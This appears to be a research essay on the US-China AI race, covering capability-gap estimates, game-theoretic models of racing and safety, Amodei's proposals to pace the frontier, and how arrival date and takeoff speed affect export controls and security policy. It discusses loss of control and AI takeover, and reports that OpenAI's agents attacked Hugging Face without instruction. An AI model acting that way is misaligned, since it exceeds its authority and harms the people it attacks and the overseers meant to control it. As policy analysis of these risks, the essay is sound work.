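| Chinese model | American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 (145.8) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 (146.5) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 (154.2) | 7.7 |
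| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (159.4) | 7.8 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the growth between the first two pairs could be noise. The gap held steady across the last two pairs.

On broad tests, the data best fit a roughly steady lag and a wider capability gap than before reasoning models. The change from three to four months for open models is too small to show that the leader is pulling away. In hacking, however, the lag fell from about eight months to five and a half, using the midpoint of each range. The capability gap would have stayed the same if progress had become about 45 percent faster, which is close to METR's estimate of 40 percent for all developers, though METR was not measuring hacking in particular. CAISI's hacking scores, as The Decoder describes them, have risen for both countries since early 2025, with China consistently behind.

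A steady lag is consistent with continued diffusion. If American laboratories really do research 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese laboratory working alone would make only about six months of American progress in a year and fall another six months behind. The lag has not grown nearly that much. Either copying and other help from abroad make up the difference, or Chinese researchers get more out of their chips than Parrack's estimate implies.

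Most of these measurements also end between April and July 2026, too early to show much of the effect that faster research at Anthropic and OpenAI might have on the gap. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's scores are now rising by 29 points a year. If the whole American frontier moved at that pace and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow from 8 points to 17. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point makes AI research 9 percent more productive. If that is right, an 8-point lead makes the leader's researchers about twice as productive as the follower's, and a 17-point lead would make them over four times as productive.

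## How does the risk of losing control change the value of arriving first?

Arriving first at advanced AI benefits a country only if it still controls the AI afterwards. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50 to 80 percent, but haste lowers its chance of keeping control from 90 to 50 percent. Its chance of arriving first and staying in control then falls from 45 to 40 percent. The total loss is larger, because an AI that escapes control could also ruin the country that would otherwise have safely finished second.

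A fast takeoff makes this trade-off more severe because, as Alexander pointed out, it raises both the value of a lead and the risk of losing control.

### Less time at every level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume for simplicity that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Safety researchers then have each generation of AI for half as long before a more capable one replaces it, so they have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level. By the same reasoning, if capability doubled every month instead of every six months, they would have a sixth of the time. Automated researchers could make up for this if companies used them on safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push companies to use most AI labour to increase capability.

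Some of the necessary work isn't technical. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and the United States and China would need time to negotiate an agreement that would remove the loser's reason to start a preventive war. Better AI can't speed up either process very much.

Racing also makes existing safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its best AI stays below the capability level the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research tests whether a developer is approaching that limit. These tests help only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a close race may feel that it can't.

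### The case for having a lead to spend

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem, and wants a two-year lead so that the leader can stop without falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing, but they describe a related argument for it. To learn how to control very capable AI, researchers may need to study it and use it to help with their work. Slowing down would then delay safety research too.

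However, a leader that pauses gives up some of its lead. If it is six months ahead and stops for six months, its rival catches up and the supposedly decisive advantage is gone. Aschenbrenner's leader avoids this because it would still be 18 months ahead after its pause. A leader only a few months ahead can't be cautious without giving up its chance of dominance.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how much caution a lead allows. Each team in their model has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or how much they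 mind losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader's is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. That would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise safety to that level without being overtaken. The leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger or the enmity *e* is lower.

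The implications for takeoff speed depend on what the leader must give up for safety. If safety work takes a fixed number of months, faster progress increases both the leader's advantage in capability and the capability it gives up by stopping to do that work. These effects cancel, so Δ is the lead in months divided by the months that complete safety would take. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and complete safety would take a year. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can do all the safety work, but with an enmity of 1 it can do only half. A fast takeoff probably raises enmity, because coming second matters more, so the same six-month lead would allow less safety work.

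More teams also make disaster more likely in this model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that information about rivals does too. Two teams that know they are almost level will cut safety nearly to zero, whereas teams unsure who is ahead may cut it less.

### Discouraged followers and leapfrogging

Economists had studied similar races for patents since the late 1970s. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed that a firm only slightly ahead can make its rival give up. The rival knows that the leader would match any burst of effort, so it has no reason to keep spending. However, if the follower can leapfrog the leader, perhaps through a breakthrough or because the leader notices its progress too late, both firms have reason to keep competing hard. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that a leader tries harder than a follower,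 and that both try harder as the gap closes.

In an AI race, followers that can copy methods, distil models or steal weights have good reason to keep going, and a gap of a few months is small enough to keep both sides working hard. A leader would lose little by slowing down if its rivals had given up, but a pause would give a discouraged follower a reason to start again.

Unlike those models, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes the possibility that research destroys the prize for everyone. Two firms choose how fast to advance their AI and can change speed at any time. The safe level of capability rises at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable AI is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

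If the risk is low, the firms always race in equilibrium. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm that is ahead stops at some distance above the safe level until either that level or its rival catches up. The leader uses its lead to be cautious purely out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, firms might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

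The speed at which AI could improve affects this result. Suppose that the risk is constant above the safe level. Two equal firms would then both prefer to stay at the safe level forever if the yearly risk from racing is greater than

(*m* − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

Here *m* is the fastest the firms can advance, which Fudenberg and Koh set to 1, and *g* is how fast safety advances. The difference *α* − *β* is how much profits grow when both firms advance by one unit. If profits grow by 4 percent per unit and safety advances by half a unit a year, the risk must exceed 2 percent a year when firms can advance one unit a year, and 6 percent when they can advance two. A faster potential takeoff therefore makes racing more tempting unless it also makes racing more dangerous. It might well do so, since AI would move past the safe level sooner.

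Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. A firm that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds, especially in a fast takeoff.

### When racing stops being the obvious choice

Advocates of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off holding back but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs to this dilemma, then adjust them to reflect their objections. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

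| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | With the dangers of a race | With a smaller prize as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the dangers of a race lowers each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. This makes the race worse for everyone but doesn't give either country a reason to stop, because 1 is still better than the 0 it would get by holding back alone.

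If the prize for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. Racing is then no longer strictly the best choice in every case, though it is still better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify a smaller prize partly by doubting that whoever builds AGI first will get far enough ahead to dominate. The prize would have to fall below 3 for a country to prefer holding back when its rival does, and even then each would have to trust the other to hold back.

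The order would change in another way if losing control were worse than losing the race. If both countries raced, the outcome would then be worth less than 0, and a country should hold back even if its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their tables.

Roussel and colleagues build their model around the risk of losing control. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to "pause", meaning to take full precautions. A state that pauses can still arrive first, but is less likely to. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. If that happens, both states lose *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

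The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so at 1 the winner takes everything. Roussel and colleagues include in *W* how quickly winning turns into military advantage, so takeoff speed would affect the payoffs through *W*. A fast takeoff should raise *W*, but it could also raise the chance of losing control, which they hold fixed at 15 percent.

Their formulas can show what happens if both change. The last two columns give the value of *C* above which two equally capable states would pause, when each state is fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence.

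| Winner's advantage | Chance that a racing winner loses control | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 percent | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 15 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 30 percent | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A larger prize makes racing more attractive. But if the takeoff that enlarges the prize also doubles the danger, both states become more willing to pause than they were at the start. The last row assumes that racing improves a state's chances no more than before. Since *W* can't exceed 1, it can increase by at most 43 percent from 0.7. For a state whose rival is pausing, an increase in the danger from 15 to about 22 percent would outweigh that.

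In this model, a lead makes the leading state more careful but can't make the follower careful. Suppose one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both take the same precautions, and *W* is 1. The leader will pause if its rival does, however small the cost of losing control (*C*), and will pause even if its rival races once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The follower will race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

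This isn't independent support for the payoff tables, since Dung worked on both papers, and two of the other authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The model also ends the race when one state succeeds, but in reality the loser might keep going and lose control of its own AI later.

### Gan's model of three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the prize for arriving early speeds up a takeoff. In its model, three companies divide their compute between research, safety and customers. The takeoff begins with AI that automates the engineering of new AI and ends with AI that is better than human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

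In Gan's model, if nobody limits the companies, they put half their compute into research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the takeoff length and the chance of catastrophe from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and fits the model to them, so they are not predictions. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

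The difference arises because a company that delays for a month gives up some of its chance of winning the market but receives only part of the benefit in safety. It accepts the delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, which Gan assumes is half. The contest sensitivity, *κ*, is how strongly the market rewards a month's head start. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three companies, the formula gives 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, no company gains or loses ground by waiting, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by as little as 0.25 percent.

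If the prize went to a company chosen by lottery, the takeoff would last 55 months even without a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. The effect would be stronger if every company published its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. By this reasoning, the diffusion that reduces the value of a lead could also make the race safer, although Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

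If one company slows to the common rule's pace by itself, it achieves much less. The others reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

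Gan also varies the length of the takeoff, while keeping the contest sensitivity fixed.

| Length of takeoff with half of compute on research | Share of compute that racing companies choose | Length of the takeoff they get | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95 percent | 7 months | 77 percent |
| 12 months | 95 percent | 9.4 months | 79 percent |
| 18 months | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
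| 24 months | 37 percent | 26 months | 70 percent |
| 36 months | 33 percent | 39.2 months | 66 percent |

Companies race harder when the takeoff is short because delay achieves less, not because speed makes arriving first more valuable. Gan assumes that a takeoff at half of compute carries the same 75 percent risk whatever its length, so a shorter one has a higher risk per month. Waiting a month gives safety researchers more time, but it also adds a month of living with dangerous AI. In a short takeoff, that month's higher risk cancels more of the benefit of waiting.

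The model can't show whether a faster takeoff raises the payoff from leading, because Gan fixes *κ*, which sets how much a head start improves a company's odds, at the same value whether the takeoff lasts 9 months or 36. If leads matter more when progress is fast, *κ* should be higher in a short takeoff and lower in a long one. In the 18-month case, halving *κ* reduces research from 50 to 8 percent of compute and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, while doubling *κ* raises research to the 95 percent limit. Racing in a 36-month takeoff could therefore be much milder than the table suggests.

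The 69-month figure is also not an estimate of the best pace for society, because Gan counts only the companies' potential gains and losses. This leaves out the people who would benefit from earlier AI and most of the victims of a catastrophe.

### Amodei's proposal to spend the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to doubt that the United States could slow AI development. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if it did "absolutely correct". In January 2026, he still thought autocracies would keep going if democracies stopped, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*.

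By September, Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said after the attack that companies might have to pace development.

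Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. They can learn far more from today's models, so he expects an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument for saving a lead until AI is capable enough for the extra time to be useful. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies then agree to limit the pace of development and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

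Until China agrees, Amodei would slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. His reason, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expects Chinese projects either to lose control of their AI or to keep control and be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what the lead would be in, how large it must be and how long it would last. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. A higher score matters to national security only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. Bauschard also thinks it is contradictory to warn that AI could escape human control but assume, when discussing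 China, that it will obey whichever government builds it.

The contradiction is less complete than Bauschard suggests, since Amodei does consider that China might lose control. But he describes American companies as carefully preventing a loss of control, soon after arguing that the whole industry, including his own company, has had incidents like OpenAI's. If American control is also in doubt, an American lead is worth less than he implies. Others criticized him from the opposite side, including Leavy (2026) in an UnHerd article titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

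The American lead also appears too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei wants, even if all of it were used. Recent estimates put the lead at about four to nine months.

The lead might last longer than that if slowing the leader also slows the follower. The AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to hold China back, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests the same but calls it speculation, and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on public American models. Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because of its much larger supply of compute. A steadier pace may also lose less time than it seems to, since OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

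Amodei (2026) described a different use for a lead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The leading company can pull others towards safer practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He again rejected a pause, but suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

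Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of that rule in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout the takeoff. The United States could probably accept delays of this size without falling behind.

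But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would fall back on the lead and resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

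## Does the arrival date still matter once takeoff speed is taken into account?

A country can use a lead, whether for dominance or for caution, only if it has one when advanced AI arrives. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, puts the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Other recent estimates run as high as nine months. The value of a nine-month lead can be worked out for four cases, in which AI arrives early or late and then takes off fast or slowly.

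### The same nine months in four cases

Suppose AI matches human experts in either 2028 or 2048, then becomes about 1,000 times more capable, or doubles ten times, before it reaches a limit. In a fast takeoff, capability doubles every month and the leader reaches the limit in ten months. In a slow one, it doubles every year and the leader takes ten years. In both cases, the follower takes the same path nine months later, without copying anything from the leader.

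| Arrival and takeoff | What the leader gains | For how long | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, fast | AI up to 512 times as capable as the follower's | More than tenfold for about a year | Laboratories stop theft with roughly today's security, and the leader keeps control of its AI |
| 2048, fast | The same | The same | The same country still leads after 20 years, and its rivals have not built good defences |
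| 2028, slow | AI about 1.7 times as capable | About ten years | The leader turns a modest edge into wealth and chips faster than followers catch up |
| 2048, slow | The same | The same | As in 2028, and the leader still has more compute |

In the fast cases, the leader's AI is 512 times as capable as the follower's when the follower reaches human level. The leader reaches the limit a month later, and the follower catches up nine months after that. The leader therefore has about a year to do something its rival can't undo, which is little time to build factories or disarm a nuclear power. In the slow cases, the leader has a decade but never much of an advantage, so it would have to compound a modest advantage through the economy.

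With the same takeoff speed and the same nine-month lead, the leader gains exactly as much in 2048 as in 2028. The arrival date still matters because it affects whether those conditions are met, including whether the same country has a nine-month lead.

### What the date decides

Early arrival favours whoever is ahead now, and the United States is ahead in both models and compute. The compute gap may still be growing. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) projects that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

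Nobody can extend that trend to 2048 with any confidence. Hass (2026) notes in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* that Chinese policymakers have good reason to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. If the American advantage in compute stayed at nine to one until 2035, when China solved its chip shortage, and then shrank by a third each year, the two countries would have equal compute in 2040. The United States would then have its full ninefold advantage if takeoff began in 2028, but no advantage if it began in 2048, when China might be ahead.

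The date also affects security. AI companies can't quickly secure themselves against the most capable states, so a takeoff in 2028 might start in laboratories that those states could steal from. Twenty years would be long enough to build much better defences, if companies were willing to pay for them, though hackers would also have better AI by then. Followers could also use the time to protect themselves from the leader. China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal, so each year of delay probably makes China harder to disarm.

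Governments might also choose when superintelligence arrives. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors propose delaying it until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. If this worked, hardly anyone would have a lead by then.

### Are the date and the speed linked?

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano pointed out that a slow takeoff means AI has large effects on the world sooner, because weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence exists. If superintelligence arrives at the start of 2040, a ten-year takeoff requires AI to match human experts in 2030, while a ten-month takeoff doesn't require this until March 2039. Two forecasters who agree on 2040 could therefore still disagree about whether the race will last a decade or a few months.

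Late arrival could also cause a fast takeoff. If a missing idea delays human-level AI by five years while the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, there will be 32 times as many chips when someone finds the idea. They could then immediately run 32 times as many copies of the first human-level AI. Concern about this compute overhang led many at OpenAI to prefer an early arrival. However, the argument fails if researchers are short of chips instead of ideas, because AI would then arrive when there were barely enough chips for it and none to spare for speeding up the takeoff.

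The first reasoning models exploited a small overhang. Amodei explained in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that companies had spent so little on the new stage of training that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Progress sped up, but followers could afford the increase too. Amodei called this a "crossover point", when any of several companies could make a good reasoning model if it started with a strong base model. An overhang can therefore speed up progress while shortening the leader's lead in months, as long as followers also have spare chips.

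Davidson modelled the connection between timing and speed in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, so his takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. He tentatively gave a 10 percent chance that this would take less than three months, 25 percent less than a year, 50 percent less than three years, and 80 percent less than ten years.

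In Davidson's analysis, AI that is easier to build arrives sooner and probably takes off faster, because less extra compute separates partial from full automation. But for a given difficulty, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner, because partly capable AI has longer to speed up research. This second result agrees with Christiano's point.

The 2023 forecast is now partly out of date. Davidson's model let investment surge once AI proved valuable, and much of that surge may already have happened. The United States and China are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, according to *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), so another hundredfold increase would be hard to pay for. But Davidson's later work with Eth suggests that software alone could drive an explosion. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration also fits the 2023 model, in which research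 speeds up well before AI can do all of it. If AI passed the 20 percent mark in 2026, which is only a guess, the old forecast would give even odds of full automation by 2029.

We can infer little about takeoff speed from AI's arrival date alone, but we can infer more from the reason it arrived then. If AI arrives early because it was easy to build, a fast takeoff becomes more likely. If it arrives late because chips were scarce, a slow takeoff becomes more likely. If it arrives late because researchers were missing an idea, takeoff could be faster than in either of the other cases.

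### What the four cases imply for race policy

| Case | Chip export controls | Model security | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, fast | Valuable if they work before the takeoff, whatever happens later | Urgent, and probably the leader's weakest point | Little time to pay off |
| Late, fast | Valuable only if they still work by then | Years to prepare | Helps the leader enter the takeoff with a larger economy |
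| Early, slow | Pay off gradually, through more compute each year | Useful, but a single theft matters less | Probably the main source of advantage |
| Late, slow | Likely to weaken as China makes better chips | Much like protecting other industrial secrets | Probably the main source of advantage |

A crash programme to reach AGI makes most sense if AGI will arrive soon and take off fast, which is also when haste is most dangerous. If AGI is decades away but takeoff will be fast, a country needs to be ahead on a date it can't predict, so it would do better to invest in research, chips and electricity than to exhaust its resources on a crash programme now.

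### Chip controls and the calendar

Amodei's 2025 essay uses a predicted arrival date to defend chip controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have enough chips. If China couldn't get enough, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least temporarily. They might then make their lead durable, because AI can help build smarter AI. Amodei thought controls could keep China from getting enough chips because smugglers might hide $1 billion worth but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

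This argument depends on AI arriving before China can make enough good chips of its own, and then improving itself quickly enough that the lead doesn't fade. However, Amodei also feared that even with equally good AI, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and that part of the argument would hold even in a slow takeoff.

The expected arrival date of transformative AI has since moved. In a statement about the Paris AI summit in early 2025, Anthropic said such AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. In May 2026, Anthropic expected it by 2028, and argued that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A delay of a year or two gives China longer to adapt to the controls, though it doesn't refute the case for them.

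Later events also provide a rough check on the 2025 essay's reasoning. Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. He expected that growing training budgets would quickly end the period when several companies could make good reasoning models. Almost two years later, Chinese companies are still only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can take a small gap as a reason to tighten the controls and a large gap as proof that they work.

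Critics of US policy also question what the winner of the race would gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how that policy came to rest on a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". In a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, the question is what could happen in six months to put the winner in a categorically different position. The four cases show that the answer depends on takeoff speed.

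Another worry is that export controls push China to make its own chips faster. Anthropic replies that China launched its major chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make advanced chips in the quantity or quality it needs. This is a good answer if takeoff happens in 2028, but not if it happens in 2048, when China will have had another 20 years to improve its chips.

Parrack's compute argument for controls doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. With 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese laboratory and equally good AI, an American laboratory could match its rival's research speed using about 29 percent of its chips. Parrack suggests spending much of the rest on safety and security. The United States would also have more AI workers throughout its economy. It would have these benefits every year, whether superintelligence arrived in 2028, in 2048 or never.

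Export controls meant to secure more compute over the long run have to last for decades, so China's progress in chip-making weakens the case for them much more than it does when the goal is to win by 2028. With that aim, the harm from any one sale also depends on how many chips it includes. When the United States moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Amodei said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison makes more sense for someone who expects a decisive threshold soon than for someone who wants more compute over the long run.

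Anthropic justifies controls in two ways. It wants a large lead by 2028, and it argues that a compute advantage compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If the second argument is right, controls could matter in a slow takeoff too. But the gap has been steady since 2025, which suggests that copying has so far cancelled much of the compounding.

### Security and adoption

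If a follower steals the leader's best model nine months into a takeoff, it immediately gains AI 512 times better than its own in the fast case, but only 1.7 times better in the slow case. The theft could therefore end the lead in a fast takeoff but only narrow it in a slow one. Good security takes years to build, so a company that waits for signs of a fast takeoff will probably start too late.

In a slow takeoff, a government might even want its companies to share more. Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, discuss this in a *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing towards it, they favour protecting models and data centres against theft and sabotage and tightening chip controls as far as the government could enforce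 them. But if AI levels off and copying is easy, they think secrecy would achieve little and the United States might do better to release or widely license safe versions of important systems, so that the world runs on American technology instead of Chinese.

Wide adoption follows the opposite pattern because it takes time to pay off. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that models merely close to the frontier can make manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and finance much more productive if companies use them widely. They think China may be years ahead in adoption. China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. Only 40 percent of American and European firms have adopted AI, often superficially.

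China's robots and ports show that it can deploy machines quickly, but they are weak evidence that its offices and laboratories will make better use of advanced AI. Klaassen and McDonald also cite a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. They conclude that safety testing and worker protections would speed up adoption in democracies by earning trust. If they are right, caution could strengthen a country's position in a slow takeoff, even though it uses up the lead in a fast one.

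Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five races, of which the race to AGI is only one. Two others are the races to adopt AI in the national security agencies and in the wider economy. Kahl and Mitre expect a lead at the frontier to matter less as advanced models become more accessible. Anthropic considers model capability the most important front in the competition, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Anthropic's ranking makes more sense if takeoff is fast, while faster adoption is more likely to make up for weaker models if takeoff is slow.

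A fast takeoff might still reward adoption by armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy new capabilities, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, within weeks. Deployment that fast is more plausible for software than for new hardware.

### Strategies that do not bet on one case

Nobody knows which of these cases to expect. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if larger models keep improving predictably, but that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. Several strategists therefore want policies that would work in more than one future.

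Sullivan and Feldman recommend testing each policy against eight possible worlds, defined by three questions: whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. A government would plan for the world it thinks most likely, protect itself against the worst ones, and change course as the evidence changes. The arrival date isn't one of the questions. Omitting it is reasonable if the date matters mainly because it affects who leads and how easily others can follow, but the questions then don't cover how long a government has to build its defences.

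RAND went further in 2026 with a strategy called Freedom of Action, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. It aims to preserve the ability of the United States to secure a geopolitical advantage, and of humanity to survive with control over its future, without first deciding how to do so. RAND identifies five main uncertainties:

- How soon AI will become so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits.
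- Whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably.
- Whether countries can cooperate to restrain development.
- Whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- Whether a government can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad.

Different answers lead to very different strategies. If a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it, seeking dominance alone may be sensible. If restraint is possible, the United States could develop superintelligence jointly with China or seek a verified global halt. If restraint fails but suppression works, it could stop its own most advanced work and threaten to destroy foreign programmes. RAND also includes, as a last resort, self-sustaining settlements where some people could survive.

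RAND would delay the choice and spend money on preparations such as AI safety research, ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, reform of the national security agencies, and emergency plans. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the United States is mostly following the strategy RAND calls acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety. He compares this to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

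A government can keep its options open most easily in a slow takeoff, when it has years to watch events before committing. A fast takeoff in 2028 would leave only months to choose, and a verified halt would be impossible unless the means of verification already existed. The preparations that take longest therefore need to start first. Preparing for one option can also undermine another. If the United States visibly prepared to dominate, China would have less reason to join a project to develop AI jointly.

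*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. These measures would protect a country whether it led the race or followed.

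The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that there is anything to win, and told Sweet that the race has no finish line. He compared the best models to cars that can go 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers but not to people who would be happy with 100. He thinks the very best AI is essential for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may not work, and useful for some cutting-edge research, but that everyone else can increasingly manage with much less.

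Furman also doubts that one company will take most of the market. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching between them is fairly easy. He expects China and the United States to learn from each other's discoveries.

Furman's exception for research may be more important than it seems. If the research is into AI itself, the few users who need the best model include the companies building the next one. In a slow takeoff, those companies would gain a little each year, and everyone else could use cheaper models without falling far behind. In a fast takeoff, an advantage in AI research could become an advantage in every other field within months.
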